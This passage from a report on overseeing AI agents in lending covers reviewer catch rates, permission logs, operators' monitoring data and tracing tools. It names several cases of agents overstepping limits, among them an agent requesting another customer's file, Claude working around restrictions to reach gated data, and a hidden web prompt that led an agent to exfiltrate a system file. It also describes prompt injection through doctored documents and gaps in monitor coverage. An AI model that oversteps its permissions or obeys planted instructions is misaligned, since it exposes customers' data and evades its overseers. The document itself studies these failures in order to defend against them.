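| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 67% | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 85% | 5% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 69% | 9% | 35% |

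The pass rates exaggerate the problem, because one unresolved gap is enough to fail a task. The share of gaps that the agents asked about is a fairer measure, but it is still low. Between 26% and 57% of their questions were relevant. The GPT models tended to start work without detecting the gaps. A confidence threshold cannot fix this, because an agent that has not detected a gap has no uncertainty to report. Every task contained gaps, so the benchmark does not measure how often agents would interrupt staff over a complete application.

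Training a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward for well-chosen questions improved both its questions and its pass rate, and the gains carried over between the two kinds of task. In its guide, OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as more likely than earlier models to ask for clarification instead of making assumptions, and offers prompts for developers who want fewer questions. The guide gives no figures on whether Astra asks at the right moments. A lender that adopts a prompt to reduce questions should treat it as a change to its escalation policy and record the prompt version.

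### Whether reviewers catch the errors

The cost table is based on the assumption that reviewers catch every wrong decision that reaches them. If they catch 90% of the 40, four get through. Together with the ten errors among automated runs, that makes 14 wrong outcomes per 1,000. If they catch half, the total rises to 30.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on this and on *anchoring*, where people agree with an AI's decision more often if they see it before forming their own view. It also cites work on how acceptance of clinical alerts changes with fatigue, and accounts from software developers who approve so many requests that they stop reading them. Broad evidence supports both effects, but the review gives no figure for the share of an agent's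 errors that reviewers catch, and much of the research concerns other kinds of system, so a lender cannot take its own catch rate from this literature.

A stricter limit could even lead to more wrong outcomes if it overloads reviewers. Suppose they catch 90% of errors when the looser limit sends them 200 of the 1,000 cases, but only 70% when the stricter limit sends them 500 and they have to hurry. Under the stricter limit, they would miss about 14 of the 46 wrong decisions they receive. Adding the four errors among automated runs gives about 18 wrong outcomes, compared with 14 under the looser limit. These catch rates are invented, so the lender should measure its own before it raises the limit.

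An organisation can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting known errors in the review queue, one of the checks that Mitchell and colleagues recommend. If staff catch 18 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 68% to 99%, so a single month's test is only a rough guide. Another warning sign is a fall in review time while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues also caution that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that staff may start focusing on scoring well if managers use the measure to judge performance.

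Reviewers could also record their own decision before they see the agent's. This reduces anchoring and makes the count of needless escalations more reliable. When a reviewer agrees with a wrong decision, the escalation looks needless, and the lender may then escalate fewer such cases.

### Do agents push people out of oversight?

Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that overseeing agents damages the abilities oversight requires. An agent produces plans, tool calls and reasoning faster than anyone can read them, so people fall back on shortcuts such as trusting a fluent explanation. As the agent does more of the work, people get less practice and find it harder to step in when something unusual happens. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may use people's approvals as training data. If tired reviewers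 approve whatever is easy to skim, training could favour agents that produce such output.

The best reply is that much of this comes from how firms organise the work, and that better tools can reduce it. Many of the paper's examples involve someone who uses an agent and approves its actions all day. A lender's reviewer instead sees perhaps 20 selected cases a day, has the source documents at hand and has no personal stake in approving quickly. Mitchell and colleagues partly accept this, and several of their remedies are tools. But they answer that explanations can increase misplaced trust, and that no interface prevents fatigue or loss of skill without breaks, rotation and regular practice on unaided work.

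That answer is convincing about what firms need to do, but it doesn't show that oversight must decline. The evidence of lost skill comes largely from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and from people's own reports. The lender does have one specific reason to worry, which is that staff who see only escalated cases gradually lose their sense of what an ordinary application looks like. Having them decide the random sample of automated cases from scratch, without seeing the agent's answer, would give them practice with ordinary applications and also provide the missing error rate.

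## Data from deployed agents: boundary violations and human intervention

In case A-2071, the agent also tried to open another customer's file. The permission system blocked the attempt, but the lender's escalation rule used only the confidence score, so nobody found out. Blocked attempts are useful data because software can record them as they happen, before anyone knows whether the final decision was right. Anthropic and OpenAI have published accounts of unwanted actions by agents they run themselves, and Anthropic has also measured how often people approve or interrupt its coding agent.

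### What counts as an attempt

To define an attempted boundary violation precisely, let $A$ be the set of actions that the permission system allows the agent at that moment, and $B$ the set that the firm's policy allows. An action $a$ is an attempted violation if

$$a \notin A \cap B.$$

An attempt means the agent issued the call, whether or not a control blocked it. If the agent only wrote in its reasoning that another customer's file might help, that does not count as an attempt.

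Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, argue that software should decide on permission at each tool call, because that is where a model's plan becomes an action in the outside world. A valid login is not enough, since it identifies the agent but does not establish that this particular action is within the task someone gave it. Their description of a call includes whose authority it uses, the operation, the target, the limits of the task, and where the content behind the request came from. For event 6 in A-2071, the record might look like this:

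| Field | Event 6 |
|---|---|
| Request | Read the full file of customer C-1187 |
| Authority | Onboarding agent, working on case A-2071 |
| Rule | The agent may read only the applicant's own file |
| Result | Refused; nothing returned |
| Material in the input | Application form, identity policy, bureau report, passport and sanctions results |
| Next action | Decided the case three seconds later; no second request |

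The software has to add the last row afterwards, because the permission check writes its record before the agent reacts. The row is worth adding because an agent that accepts a refusal and moves on is much less worrying than one that tries three other tools to get the same file.

Event 6 is a *blocked attempt*. In a *completed violation*, the forbidden action goes through, perhaps because no check covered it or the check was faulty. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several real cases. In one group, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In another, it worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the cases involved US government agency websites. Anthropic judged that they had minimal real-world impact.

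A permission check cannot detect when an agent uses a permitted action for the wrong purpose. For example, an agent allowed to read an applicant's bureau report to assess credit might read it to choose which insurance to advertise. The call is identical for either purpose, so the log records "permission granted" both times. Finding the misuse requires comparing the call with what the agent did next. A series of permitted calls can cause a similar problem, such as when an agent that may open any applicant's file opens all of them. Surapani and colleagues list limits on such accumulation among the field's main unsolved problems.

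### Why an agent makes an attempt

The same refused request can have very different causes.

| Cause | How it could lead to event 6 | Clue in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistake | Two customers share a name, and the agent picks the wrong one | The names or numbers are nearly identical |
| Permissions set too tightly | The policy requires a look at a co-borrower's file, but the permission rule forbids it | The same refusal occurs in most joint applications |
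| Planted instructions | Hidden text in an uploaded payslip tells the agent to open the file | The request has nothing to do with the task |
| Pursuit of the task past its limits | The address does not match, so the agent looks for it in a relative's file | More attempts follow the refusal |

Each cause needs a different response. The lender should fix the search tool in the first case and the permission rule in the second. In the third, it should hold the application and inspect the document. The fourth is a reason to test the model itself and to send any run with repeated attempts to a person.

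Planted instructions are a special case because the agent's credentials are genuine. Surapani and colleagues describe them as a way around authorisation, in which the agent follows text from an untrusted document using the authority of the person who set the task. A check that verifies only the agent's identity will let such a request through if the agent has broad access. The lender's rule stopped event 6 because it made access depend on the case.

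These clues suggest a cause but don't prove it. An agent that picks the wrong customer by mistake may retry after the refusal and appear to be deliberately seeking the file. A reviewer needs the agent's full input at that step to tell the causes apart.

### Per run, per tool call or per opportunity

Suppose the lender's agent completes 3,000 runs a month, with about five tool calls in each. Suppose also that it makes 15 attempts in one month, each in a different run, and that all 15 come from the 300 runs in which the applicant shared a name with another customer. The first row below gives three rates for the same 15 events, and the other rows show how those rates change.

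| Situation | Attempts | Per run | Per tool call | Per opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 15 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 5% |
| Engineers split each tool call into two | 15 | 0.5% | 0.05% | 5% |
| Twice as many applicants share a name | 30 | 1% | 0.2% | 5% |
| The agent picks the wrong file twice as often | 30 | 1% | 0.2% | 10% |

Only the rate per opportunity shows whether the change came from the applicants, as in the second-to-last row, or from the agent, as in the last. The lender can calculate this rate only for situations it already knows to be risky. Nobody knows, for example, how many uploaded documents contain planted instructions. The rate per run is the best general figure, and the lender can add a rate per opportunity for each known risky situation. It should count repeated attempts separately, because an agent that retries one refused call four times makes five attempts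 in a single run.

The choice of denominator also affects how to read published figures. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's own coding agent, and a sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies had built on its models. The figures for those other agents are per tool call because Anthropic has no reliable way to link a customer's separate requests into a run. The paper estimates that 0.8% of the calls were irreversible, such as an email to a customer. If irreversible calls were spread evenly and independently, about one in 13 runs of ten calls would include at least one. Counting calls also gives more weight to long jobs, such as software work with hundreds of file edits.

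### When the rate falls

If the lender's count drops from 15 attempts to six the next month, with the same number of runs, the drop could be luck. Even with no change in the underlying rate, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 8% of the time.

If the drop is real, the agent may be behaving better, but the chart would look the same if the lender had loosened a permission rule, so that requests it used to refuse now went through as ordinary actions. It would also look the same if detection had become weaker, for instance because a new tool bypasses the permission check.

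The lender can test each explanation separately:

1. It runs the 15 old requests through the current permission rules. If the rules now allow nine of them, the looser rules could explain the whole fall.
2. It sends 20 forbidden requests through every tool in a test environment and counts how many reach the log. Anything short of 20 is a gap in detection.
3. It reruns a fixed set of old applications, including some with shared names, and counts the attempts.

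Loosening the rule is sometimes the right fix. If the nine requests were for co-borrowers' files that the policy required the agent to check, the old rule was too strict. The lender should still mark the date of the change on its chart.

The number of requests users refuse depends on when the agent has to ask for approval. Claude Code used to ask users by default before it ran a command or modified a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, new sessions on three of its subscription plans would start in "auto mode", in which a classifier checks the agent's actions, from 14 August 2026. A firm that counts its developers' refusals would probably see a sharp fall that month, even if the agent behaved exactly as before.

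### The comparison with near misses

Aviation and medicine have long collected reports of *near misses*, events that could have caused harm but did not. For example, a pharmacist might notice a tenfold overdose before the patient takes it. Near misses are far more common than accidents, so they reveal weak points earlier. Attempted violations can do the same for agents. If the lender's agent keeps requesting the files of other people who share a customer's name, the search tool needs fixing, even though no customer's data has leaked.

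Permission logs have one advantage over these reports because a permission check records every request it refuses. Pilots and nurses decide whether to report, so a rise in reports may only mean that people trust the reporting system more.

But a pilot can usually explain what happened, and aviation authorities encourage this by making reports confidential and waiving some penalties. An agent's explanation may not describe what caused its action, as the experiments on written reasoning found. If managers treat a high count as a failure, staff may also be tempted to lower it the easiest way, by loosening the permissions.

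The events are also less independent than near-miss reports from different pilots, because a hundred attempts by one agent may all come from a single badly worded instruction. Some attempts are attacks, as when an applicant uploads a doctored payslip and adapts after each refusal. Near-miss reporting offers little guidance on these because it mostly deals with honest mistakes.

The comparison fails completely when an agent takes a permitted action for the wrong purpose, because nobody notices at the time and so there is no near miss to record.

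### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors its internal coding agents. Its October update, *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), sets out several layers of monitoring: probes that read a model's internal activations, a model that acts as a reviewer, an investigative agent, and a further automated investigation. People then respond, with the aim of intervening before an incident gets worse.

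In a layered system like this, the flag rate depends on which layer is measured. Suppose a first layer flags 1,000 runs, a second keeps 100 of them, and people confirm five. All three counts are correct, but the largest is 200 times the smallest. A flag rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which layer it came from, and two companies' rates are not comparable unless their layers are.

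OpenAI also tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits its current internal traffic. These checks are more useful than a flag count for judging a monitor because they can reveal what it misses. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), an outside review published by the evaluation group METR, found gaps in the system's coverage. An operator can conclude little from a low number of flags without knowing what share of runs the monitor reads.

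Most of a lender's violations should be easier to find than the ones OpenAI looks for, because a fixed rule such as "only the applicant's own file" can be checked without a model's judgement. A lender would need something closer to OpenAI's system to catch permitted actions taken for the wrong purpose, and it couldn't use the activation probes if it rents its model.

Outside checks on operators' figures may become more common. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three public measures, one of which is how well the company oversees its agents' actions. Anthropic also plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access to its internal systems to monitor such measures and report incidents.

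### What approval rates mean

Human approval is the other common control on an agent's actions. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of permission prompts and warns of approval fatigue.

A high approval rate alone can't show that users have stopped paying attention, because a careful user will also approve nearly every request if nearly all of them are harmless. The important figure is the share of dangerous requests that people stop, which Anthropic measured in August. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), a commentary on the results by the software vendor Unless, gives the figures, which accompanied a trial with 1,053 paid testers. Users approved 97% of prompts. Human review caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, and the automated check caught 89%.

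If ten of 1,000 prompts were dangerous, people who approve 97% of prompts would refuse about 30. At the measured catch rate, only one or two of those refusals would stop a dangerous command, and the rest would block harmless ones. The automated check would stop about nine of the ten dangerous commands. Before relying on such a check, a firm would also need to know how many of the 990 harmless commands it would block.

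This result is a problem for firms that count an approval click as oversight. If the lender's reviewers caught only 13.6% of errors, they would miss about 35 of the 40 wrong decisions in the earlier escalation example. I expect them to do better because they have far fewer cases to approve, but this is a guess, which the lender could test by planting known errors in the queue.

Even attentive experts may not be an independent check on an agent. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly assigned which option the agent favoured, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Such choices often have more than one reasonable answer, so following the agent was not necessarily a mistake, but the random assignment makes the result strong evidence that the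 agent influenced the choice. A decision log that records only "approved by a person" leaves out this influence. The lender should also log whether the reviewer saw the agent's recommendation before deciding.

### Interruptions and requests for clarification

Users can also let an agent work and stop it when something goes wrong. Anthropic found that people move towards this as they gain experience with Claude Code. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with 750 in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it stops.)

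A fall in manual approvals does not necessarily mean that people have stopped supervising. Anthropic gives other possible explanations for these trends, including harder tasks and default settings that push new users towards approving each action. Heavy users are also unusual. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the study's publication in February had averaged about five a day.

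Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Together, these changes are better evidence of improvement than fewer interventions alone, because the higher success rate makes it less likely that people had merely stopped paying attention. However, Claude did the grading, so an independent check of the success rate would help.

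Claude Code also stops by itself to ask questions. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Claude sorted the most common reasons from 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
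|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
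| To get approval before acting | 11% | The requirements had changed | 5% |

The requests for credentials or access are the most relevant here, because an agent should ask when it reaches the limits of its permissions. The lender could count these requests alongside refused attempts. Sixty requests and 15 refused attempts in a month would suggest that the agent usually asks first, while the reverse would suggest that it usually tries without asking.

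An agent that asks more questions does not necessarily ask better ones, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Data from real use cannot show whether an agent asked the right questions because, unlike in the HiL-Bench experiments, nobody has a list of the gaps it should have asked about.

### From coding agents to credit and prescriptions

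None of these rates comes from a bank, an insurer or a hospital. The closest figure from regulated work is the escalation rate Guda and colleagues reported for their customer checks, but it does not measure how often the agents tried to exceed their permissions.

Anthropic's sample of tool calls includes some regulated work. Software engineering made up nearly half of the sample, while finance and several other fields each made up no more than a few per cent. One group of calls retrieved patients' medical records. On a scale from 1 to 10, Claude rated that group's average risk at 4.4, among the highest, and its average autonomy at 3.2.

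The main obstacle to studying financial agents is the limit on what a model provider can observe, not the number of tool calls, since even 2% of the sample would be about 20,000 calls. Anthropic could not tell whether an agent's trades were real or simulated, and a person may review the work later in a system Anthropic cannot access. Its estimate that 73% of tool calls had a person involved in some way is more likely too high than too low, because manual checks found that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

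The way people supervise coding agents may not transfer to regulated settings. Developers can run code to see whether it works, while checking a credit decision or a prescription can take as much expertise as making it. Interrupting an agent also works only if someone is watching and the action can still be reversed. A developer can undo a bad edit, but a lender may not recover a loan it has paid out, and the applicant is not there to stop the agent when it misreads a form.

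For these reasons, I would be somewhat cautious about Anthropic's argument against requiring approval for every action. Anthropic is right that such rules can create friction without improving safety, and its own 13.6% figure supports this. But it sells agents and benefits if customers have to approve less. Requiring approval still makes sense for the few actions that a lender or hospital cannot reverse, as long as the organization measures how many bad requests its reviewers stop.

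A lender could use the operators' data to decide what to measure, but it should not treat 93% approvals or 9% interruptions as normal. Those rates depend on one product's default settings and on the people who chose to use it. The lender's own permission log is a better baseline because it covers its rules and customers and can link every attempt to a case.

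## Surveys and tool reviews: why ready-made software fell short

A lender that wants a log like that would probably start with a ready-made tracing tool, which records an agent's model and tool calls so that engineers can debug them. These tools improved a lot in 2025 and 2026, but someone investigating case A-2071 months later still needs facts that the common format leaves out by default or has no field for.

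### What surveys of developers found

The most detailed independent survey is *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026). Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams and collected questionnaires from 306 people who build agents. The main results come from only the 86 questionnaires that described a system in production or in a pilot. Of these systems, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate their work.

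The hypothetical lender's ten-step runs therefore seem fairly typical. The second figure means that most of these firms judge quality mainly by reviewers' verdicts, so a tool that can't attach a verdict to its run leaves out the most important result. Two-thirds of the agents could also take minutes or longer to respond, so the few milliseconds a durable log adds would rarely matter.

The percentages are rough. Every question was optional, and only 69 people answered the one about industry and 53 the one about response times. Even a random sample of 86 answers would leave the 68% uncertain by about ten points either way, and this sample was not random. The researchers recruited through a Berkeley conference and online course, an industry meetup and their own networks. The survey also excludes agents that firms had already abandoned. Still, 44% of those who named an industry chose finance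 or banking, so the survey is more relevant to a lender than most research on coding agents.

Fifty-nine percent of the deployed agents used more than one model, and some of the teams interviewed kept an old model running beside its replacement because the upgrade broke their prompts and tests. This is a good reason to store the model version with every event, as the log for A-2071 does.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the task with it, watched it work and reviewed the result. The lender sets its limits by choosing the agent's permissions and the 0.80 confidence threshold. A trace of A-2071 would include neither unless an engineer added them.

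The developers wanted efficient rather than perfect oversight. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, but someone reviewing a credit decision has no such test. Twelve of the 17 developers interviewed worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, because confidentiality agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to talk. The interviews are good evidence that these kinds of oversight exist, but not good evidence of how common each one is.

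Naveed and colleagues' review of machine-learning monitoring found that tools largely automate detecting problems, while people still do much of the work of configuring monitors, investigating and responding. None of its 94 sources covered an entire production system. This gap is serious for a case like A-2071, where an error in a document store led to an error in a letter to the applicant.

Vendors' surveys deserve much less weight. *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), a blog post by the database company Greptime, states that 85% of organisations use generative AI for observability, citing a report from Elastic, which sells monitoring software. This figure is about AI that helps staff monitor their systems, and does not measure how many firms monitor their agents or how well they do it.

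### How a tracing tool works

In case A-2071, a tracing tool would work in five stages:

1. **Instrumentation.** A software library wraps the functions that call the model and the tools. When the agent calls the credit bureau, the wrapper notes the time, passes the call on, and notes when the answer arrives.
2. **Spans.** The library turns each call into a span with its own identifier and that of its parent, the span that started it.
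3. **Trace identifier.** All spans in the run share one trace identifier. When a call goes to another service, the library puts this identifier in the request, and the other service files its own spans under it.
4. **Collector.** A separate program gathers spans from all the services. It can remove personal details or discard some of the traces before it forwards the rest.
5. **Storage.** A database keeps the spans, and a viewer uses the parent identifiers to rebuild the run as a tree.

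For A-2071, the tree might look like this:

```
invoke_agent onboarding
├── chat                             reads the application
├── retrieval                        searches the rulebook
├── execute_tool credit_bureau
│   └── spans from the lender's own bureau gateway
├── execute_tool compare_passport
├── execute_tool search_sanctions
└── chat                             decides the case
```

If one service does not pass on the trace identifier, the tree breaks in two. This was a common problem with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools. As Greptime explains, the agent and the tool's server produced separate traces with nothing to link them. A format for passing the identifier across now exists, but both sides have to support it. Even then, the credit bureau is a separate company and is unlikely to send the lender its internal spans, so the lender's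 record ends with the bureau's response.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that supplies tracing libraries, a collector and a transport format that many monitoring products accept. It also publishes *semantic conventions*, which standardize field names so one product can read what another recorded. A group within the project began work on conventions for generative AI in April 2024.

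OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines the `invoke_agent` span, which has fields for the agent's name, the agent's version and the conversation the span belongs to. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers model calls, document retrieval and tool calls (the `execute_tool` span).

Some of these fields are useful to the lender. Each model call has one field for the model requested and another for the model that answered. If the supplier moves a general model name to a newer version, the second field shows the change, which helps to explain drift.

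The token counts give context occupancy only if the library counts correctly. The input count should include tokens the provider read from its cache, and providers report these differently. According to Greptime, Anthropic's method needed its own calculation guide. If a library left 20,000 cached tokens out of a 24,000-token input, occupancy against a 200,000-token limit would appear as 2% instead of 12%.

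The conventions have changed often:

| Version | Main changes for generative AI |
|---|---|
| 1.27 and 1.28 (2024) | Basic fields for model calls; nothing for agents, tools or retrieval |
| 1.37 (2025) | New format for inputs and outputs; a new name for the provider field |
| 1.38 | Results of quality evaluations; definitions of tools |
| 1.39 | Tool calls through MCP |
| 1.40 | Document retrieval; cached tokens |
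| 1.41 | Fixed workflows; reasoning tokens; the tool's name in the span's name |
| 1.42 (2026) | Conventions for generative AI move to a separate repository |

Version 1.27 of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for Generative AI systems* recommended the conventions for "limited non-critical workloads", which would exclude credit decisions. Later texts dropped that warning, but the conventions were still labelled "Development", which means that names and structures may change.

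OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* page now contains only a notice that the conventions have moved to a new repository. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reported in October that the new repository also used the "Development" label and had no official release by 21 August. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source projects, listed 123 open issues in the repository within weeks of its creation in May.

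### Unstable names and silent zeros

Monitoring products look for fields by name, so changing names can make their readings wrong. If a library sends a token count under a name the product doesn't recognise, the dashboard can show zero without reporting an error. *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (Groves, 2026), a talk by an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, ranks popular libraries by how well they follow the conventions. The ranking is personal, and Datadog competes with some of the products in it, but Groves gives a specific reason for each placing.

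| Library | Groves's finding in May 2026 | Possible effect on the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Pydantic AI, AWS Strands, Microsoft Agent Framework | Produce the new format directly | Little or none |
| OpenTelemetry's own Python libraries | Produce the new format only if the user switches it on | Old names by default |
| OpenLIT | Adds tool calls to the parent span | No separate span for the call to the credit bureau |
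| Spring AI | Sends numbers as text | Token totals fail unless the product converts them |
| OpenInference, Langfuse | Replace the standard names with their own | Other products may show zeros |

Under OpenTelemetry's guidance, older libraries should keep the old names by default so that an upgrade does not break existing dashboards. This is sensible for each user, but it leaves two vocabularies in use at once.

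Long retention makes this worse for the lender. By December 2026, the American credit records it must keep go back to November 2024, before most of the changes in the first table. To search its traces by model provider, the lender would need the old field name for the early part of that period and the new one for the rest. It should store the convention version with each trace and translate the field names it depends on into its own fixed set. It should also set an alert for missing fields. If 100 runs finish in a day and only 60 have a token count, the fault is probably in the logging.

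### What a default trace of case A-2071 leaves out

By late 2026, products could group a customer's runs and store complete inputs and outputs if the lender configured them to. Policy versions, permissions and human approval were still a problem. The table compares the log of A-2071 with the April 2026 text of the conventions.

| Event | Recorded by default | Optional | No dedicated field |
|---|---|---|---|
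| Application read | Model, token counts, timing | The form's text and the extracted facts | Version of the prompt |
| Policy retrieved | That a search took place, and where | The query; each document's identifier and relevance score | Version and hash; the policy in force |
| Credit bureau called | Tool name, timing, any error | What the agent asked for and what came back | Whether it had permission |
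| Another customer's file requested | At most a failed tool call | Which customer | The rule that refused it |
| Decision | Model, token counts, timing | The decision and the reasons given | The factors as separate data |
| Escalation check | Nothing, unless a developer adds a span | | The limit, and the result of the check |

The default may reveal little about the refused request. If the permission check stops the call before the tool runs, there may be no tool span. The only sign would be a model call that ended by requesting a tool, with no matching tool call after it.

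The lender has to explain a whole case, which can include several runs of the agent, each with its own trace. If the applicant sends the second proof of address a week later, the agent runs again and produces a second trace. The conversation identifier can connect the two. Honeycomb, a monitoring product, groups all traces that share this identifier, and its documentation requires it on every span in the conversation. But in the April conventions, tool spans have no conversation field, so a search by conversation could miss the call to the credit bureau. The lender can prevent this by adding its case identifier to every span, including those from its own tools. The deployment described by Guda and colleagues needed the same fix.

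**Policy version.** The retrieval format specifies at least an identifier and a relevance score for each document. An identifier such as "identity-policy" would be the same for versions 4 and 5. The lender could include the version and hash in the identifier, but it would still need a custom field to record the policy in force.

An older version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* allowed libraries to capture prompts by default, as long as users could turn this off. Now libraries should not capture them unless the user turns it on. This keeps applicants' details out of debugging tools, but a lender that keeps the default will not have the text its agent read. For production systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately, with its own access controls, and putting a reference to it on the span. A Python package added a way to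 do this in September 2025 (NewReleases' *opentelemetry-util-genai 0.1b0*), but the April text still listed a common format for these references as unfinished work.

Version 1.38 of the conventions added an event for evaluation results, with a score and a label. The lender could use it to record that a reviewer overturned a decision. The reviewer's verdict may arrive days after the run, so the case file has to contain the trace identifier. The event also has no dedicated way to record that a particular person approved a particular action. The software company TinyFish argues that the conventions are written for someone looking for bugs, and that they have no field for a human approval or for whether policy permitted a tool call. Wang's October overview mentions newer operations for planning and memory, but none for approvals.

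### Records that disappear

Tracing tools were built for services that handle huge numbers of similar requests, where engineers can learn enough from a fraction of them. Many firms therefore keep only a random sample of traces. If a firm keeps 10% of traces, a contested case that took one run has a 10% chance of being on record. If the case took two runs and the tool samples each separately, the chance that both are on record is 1%.

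Some collectors wait until a run ends and then keep every trace that contains an error. Such a collector would keep the trace of A-2071 if it counted the refused request as an error. Without that request, the run would look normal, and the collector could discard the evidence that the agent had used the wrong policy.

Storing content separately helps here, because OpenTelemetry recommends that libraries send inputs and outputs to that store whether or not the trace is sampled. The input to each model call usually includes earlier tool results, so the stored text would also show what the bureau returned. It would not show the permission rule, the policy in force or the escalation check, because these never pass through the model.

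The lender has little reason to sample. Suppose each of the ten steps sends the model 24,000 tokens, or roughly 100 kilobytes of text. The inputs for 100 cases a day then come to about 100 megabytes daily, or 75 gigabytes over 25 months. That is a modest amount of storage even with every duplicate kept, and the lender should remove most duplicates for privacy anyway.

Traces can also expire. If the product deletes them after 30 days, the traces of the January runs will be gone when the lender investigates in March. The conventions do not set a retention period, so the lender has to check this setting itself. Anyone with enough database access may also be able to edit a trace, unless the lender adds the tamper protection described earlier.

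Finally, logging software often discards records on purpose when it cannot keep up. Shaw lists several examples. NovaFabric, which records agents' runs, drops events when its collector is unreachable, because its designers decided that recording must never stop the agent. Open Policy Agent, a widely used program for permission checks, holds its decision logs in memory and drops the oldest when space runs out. The developers of a gateway for language models reported that their first audit queue silently lost data in production. These choices are reasonable for debugging, where a missing trace delays an engineer, but in a credit dispute that trace may be the only evidence.

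### Recording from inside and outside the agent

Two research tools take opposite approaches to collecting the data. AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, describe a Python package that wraps an agent's public functions while it runs. Each call produces one record when it starts and another when it finishes or fails. The package sorts the records into three kinds:

- operational records, with the function called, a summary of its inputs and result, and the time it took
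- cognitive records, with prompts, answers and any written reasoning the supplier returns
- contextual records, with calls to databases, files and outside services

All three share a trace identifier, and the package can export them to OpenTelemetry. With this design, the lender could see a policy search, the model's text about it and the database query behind it in one place. But a summary of a function's inputs may not be enough to rebuild a decision, and wrapping only public functions can miss actions that don't go through them.

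AlSayyad and colleagues describe AgentTrace's overhead as low, but they report no measurement of it and no test of whether the records help anyone find a fault. AgentTrace gives the lender a useful plan for organising a trace, but it cannot guarantee that every decision has a record, because it is designed so that a failure to write one never blocks the agent.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that records an agent's activity from outside the agent. It uses eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the operating system's kernel. The tool reads the agent's messages to and from the model at the point where the computer encrypts or decrypts them, and records the programs the agent starts, the files it opens and the connections it makes. It links each action to the model response that probably caused it by checking which program started which, whether the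 action came within a fraction of a second of the response, and whether a file name or command from the response appears in the action.

AgentSight catches actions that a wrapper can miss. In one test, a coding agent followed a link in a project's instructions to a web page with a hidden prompt, then read a system file and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 recorded events to 37, and a second language model flagged the sequence as an attack. This test shows that the method can work, but a single planted attack can't establish how often it would miss attacks or raise false alarms.

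The researchers measured the overhead with Claude Code on three tasks, running each three times with AgentSight and three times without it.

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling the repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The average overhead is 2.9%. Response times from a hosted model can vary by a second or more, so with only three runs on each side, the 1.1-second difference in the coding task may be partly chance. Still, the overhead looks small enough for most uses.

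Outside recording is most valuable for agents that can run arbitrary commands. The lender's agent has a short list of tools, so outside recording would reveal less. The lender also can't install AgentSight on a supplier's servers, and the tool captures unredacted prompts, which creates another store of personal data to protect. A lender may best use it as an occasional check on the main log. If the outside record contains a connection to the credit bureau and the decision log does not, a call has bypassed the logger. Shaw mentions a similar tool, guardscope, which compares operating system records with a permission service's decisions to find unchecked actions.

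### Is ordinary tracing with a few added fields enough?

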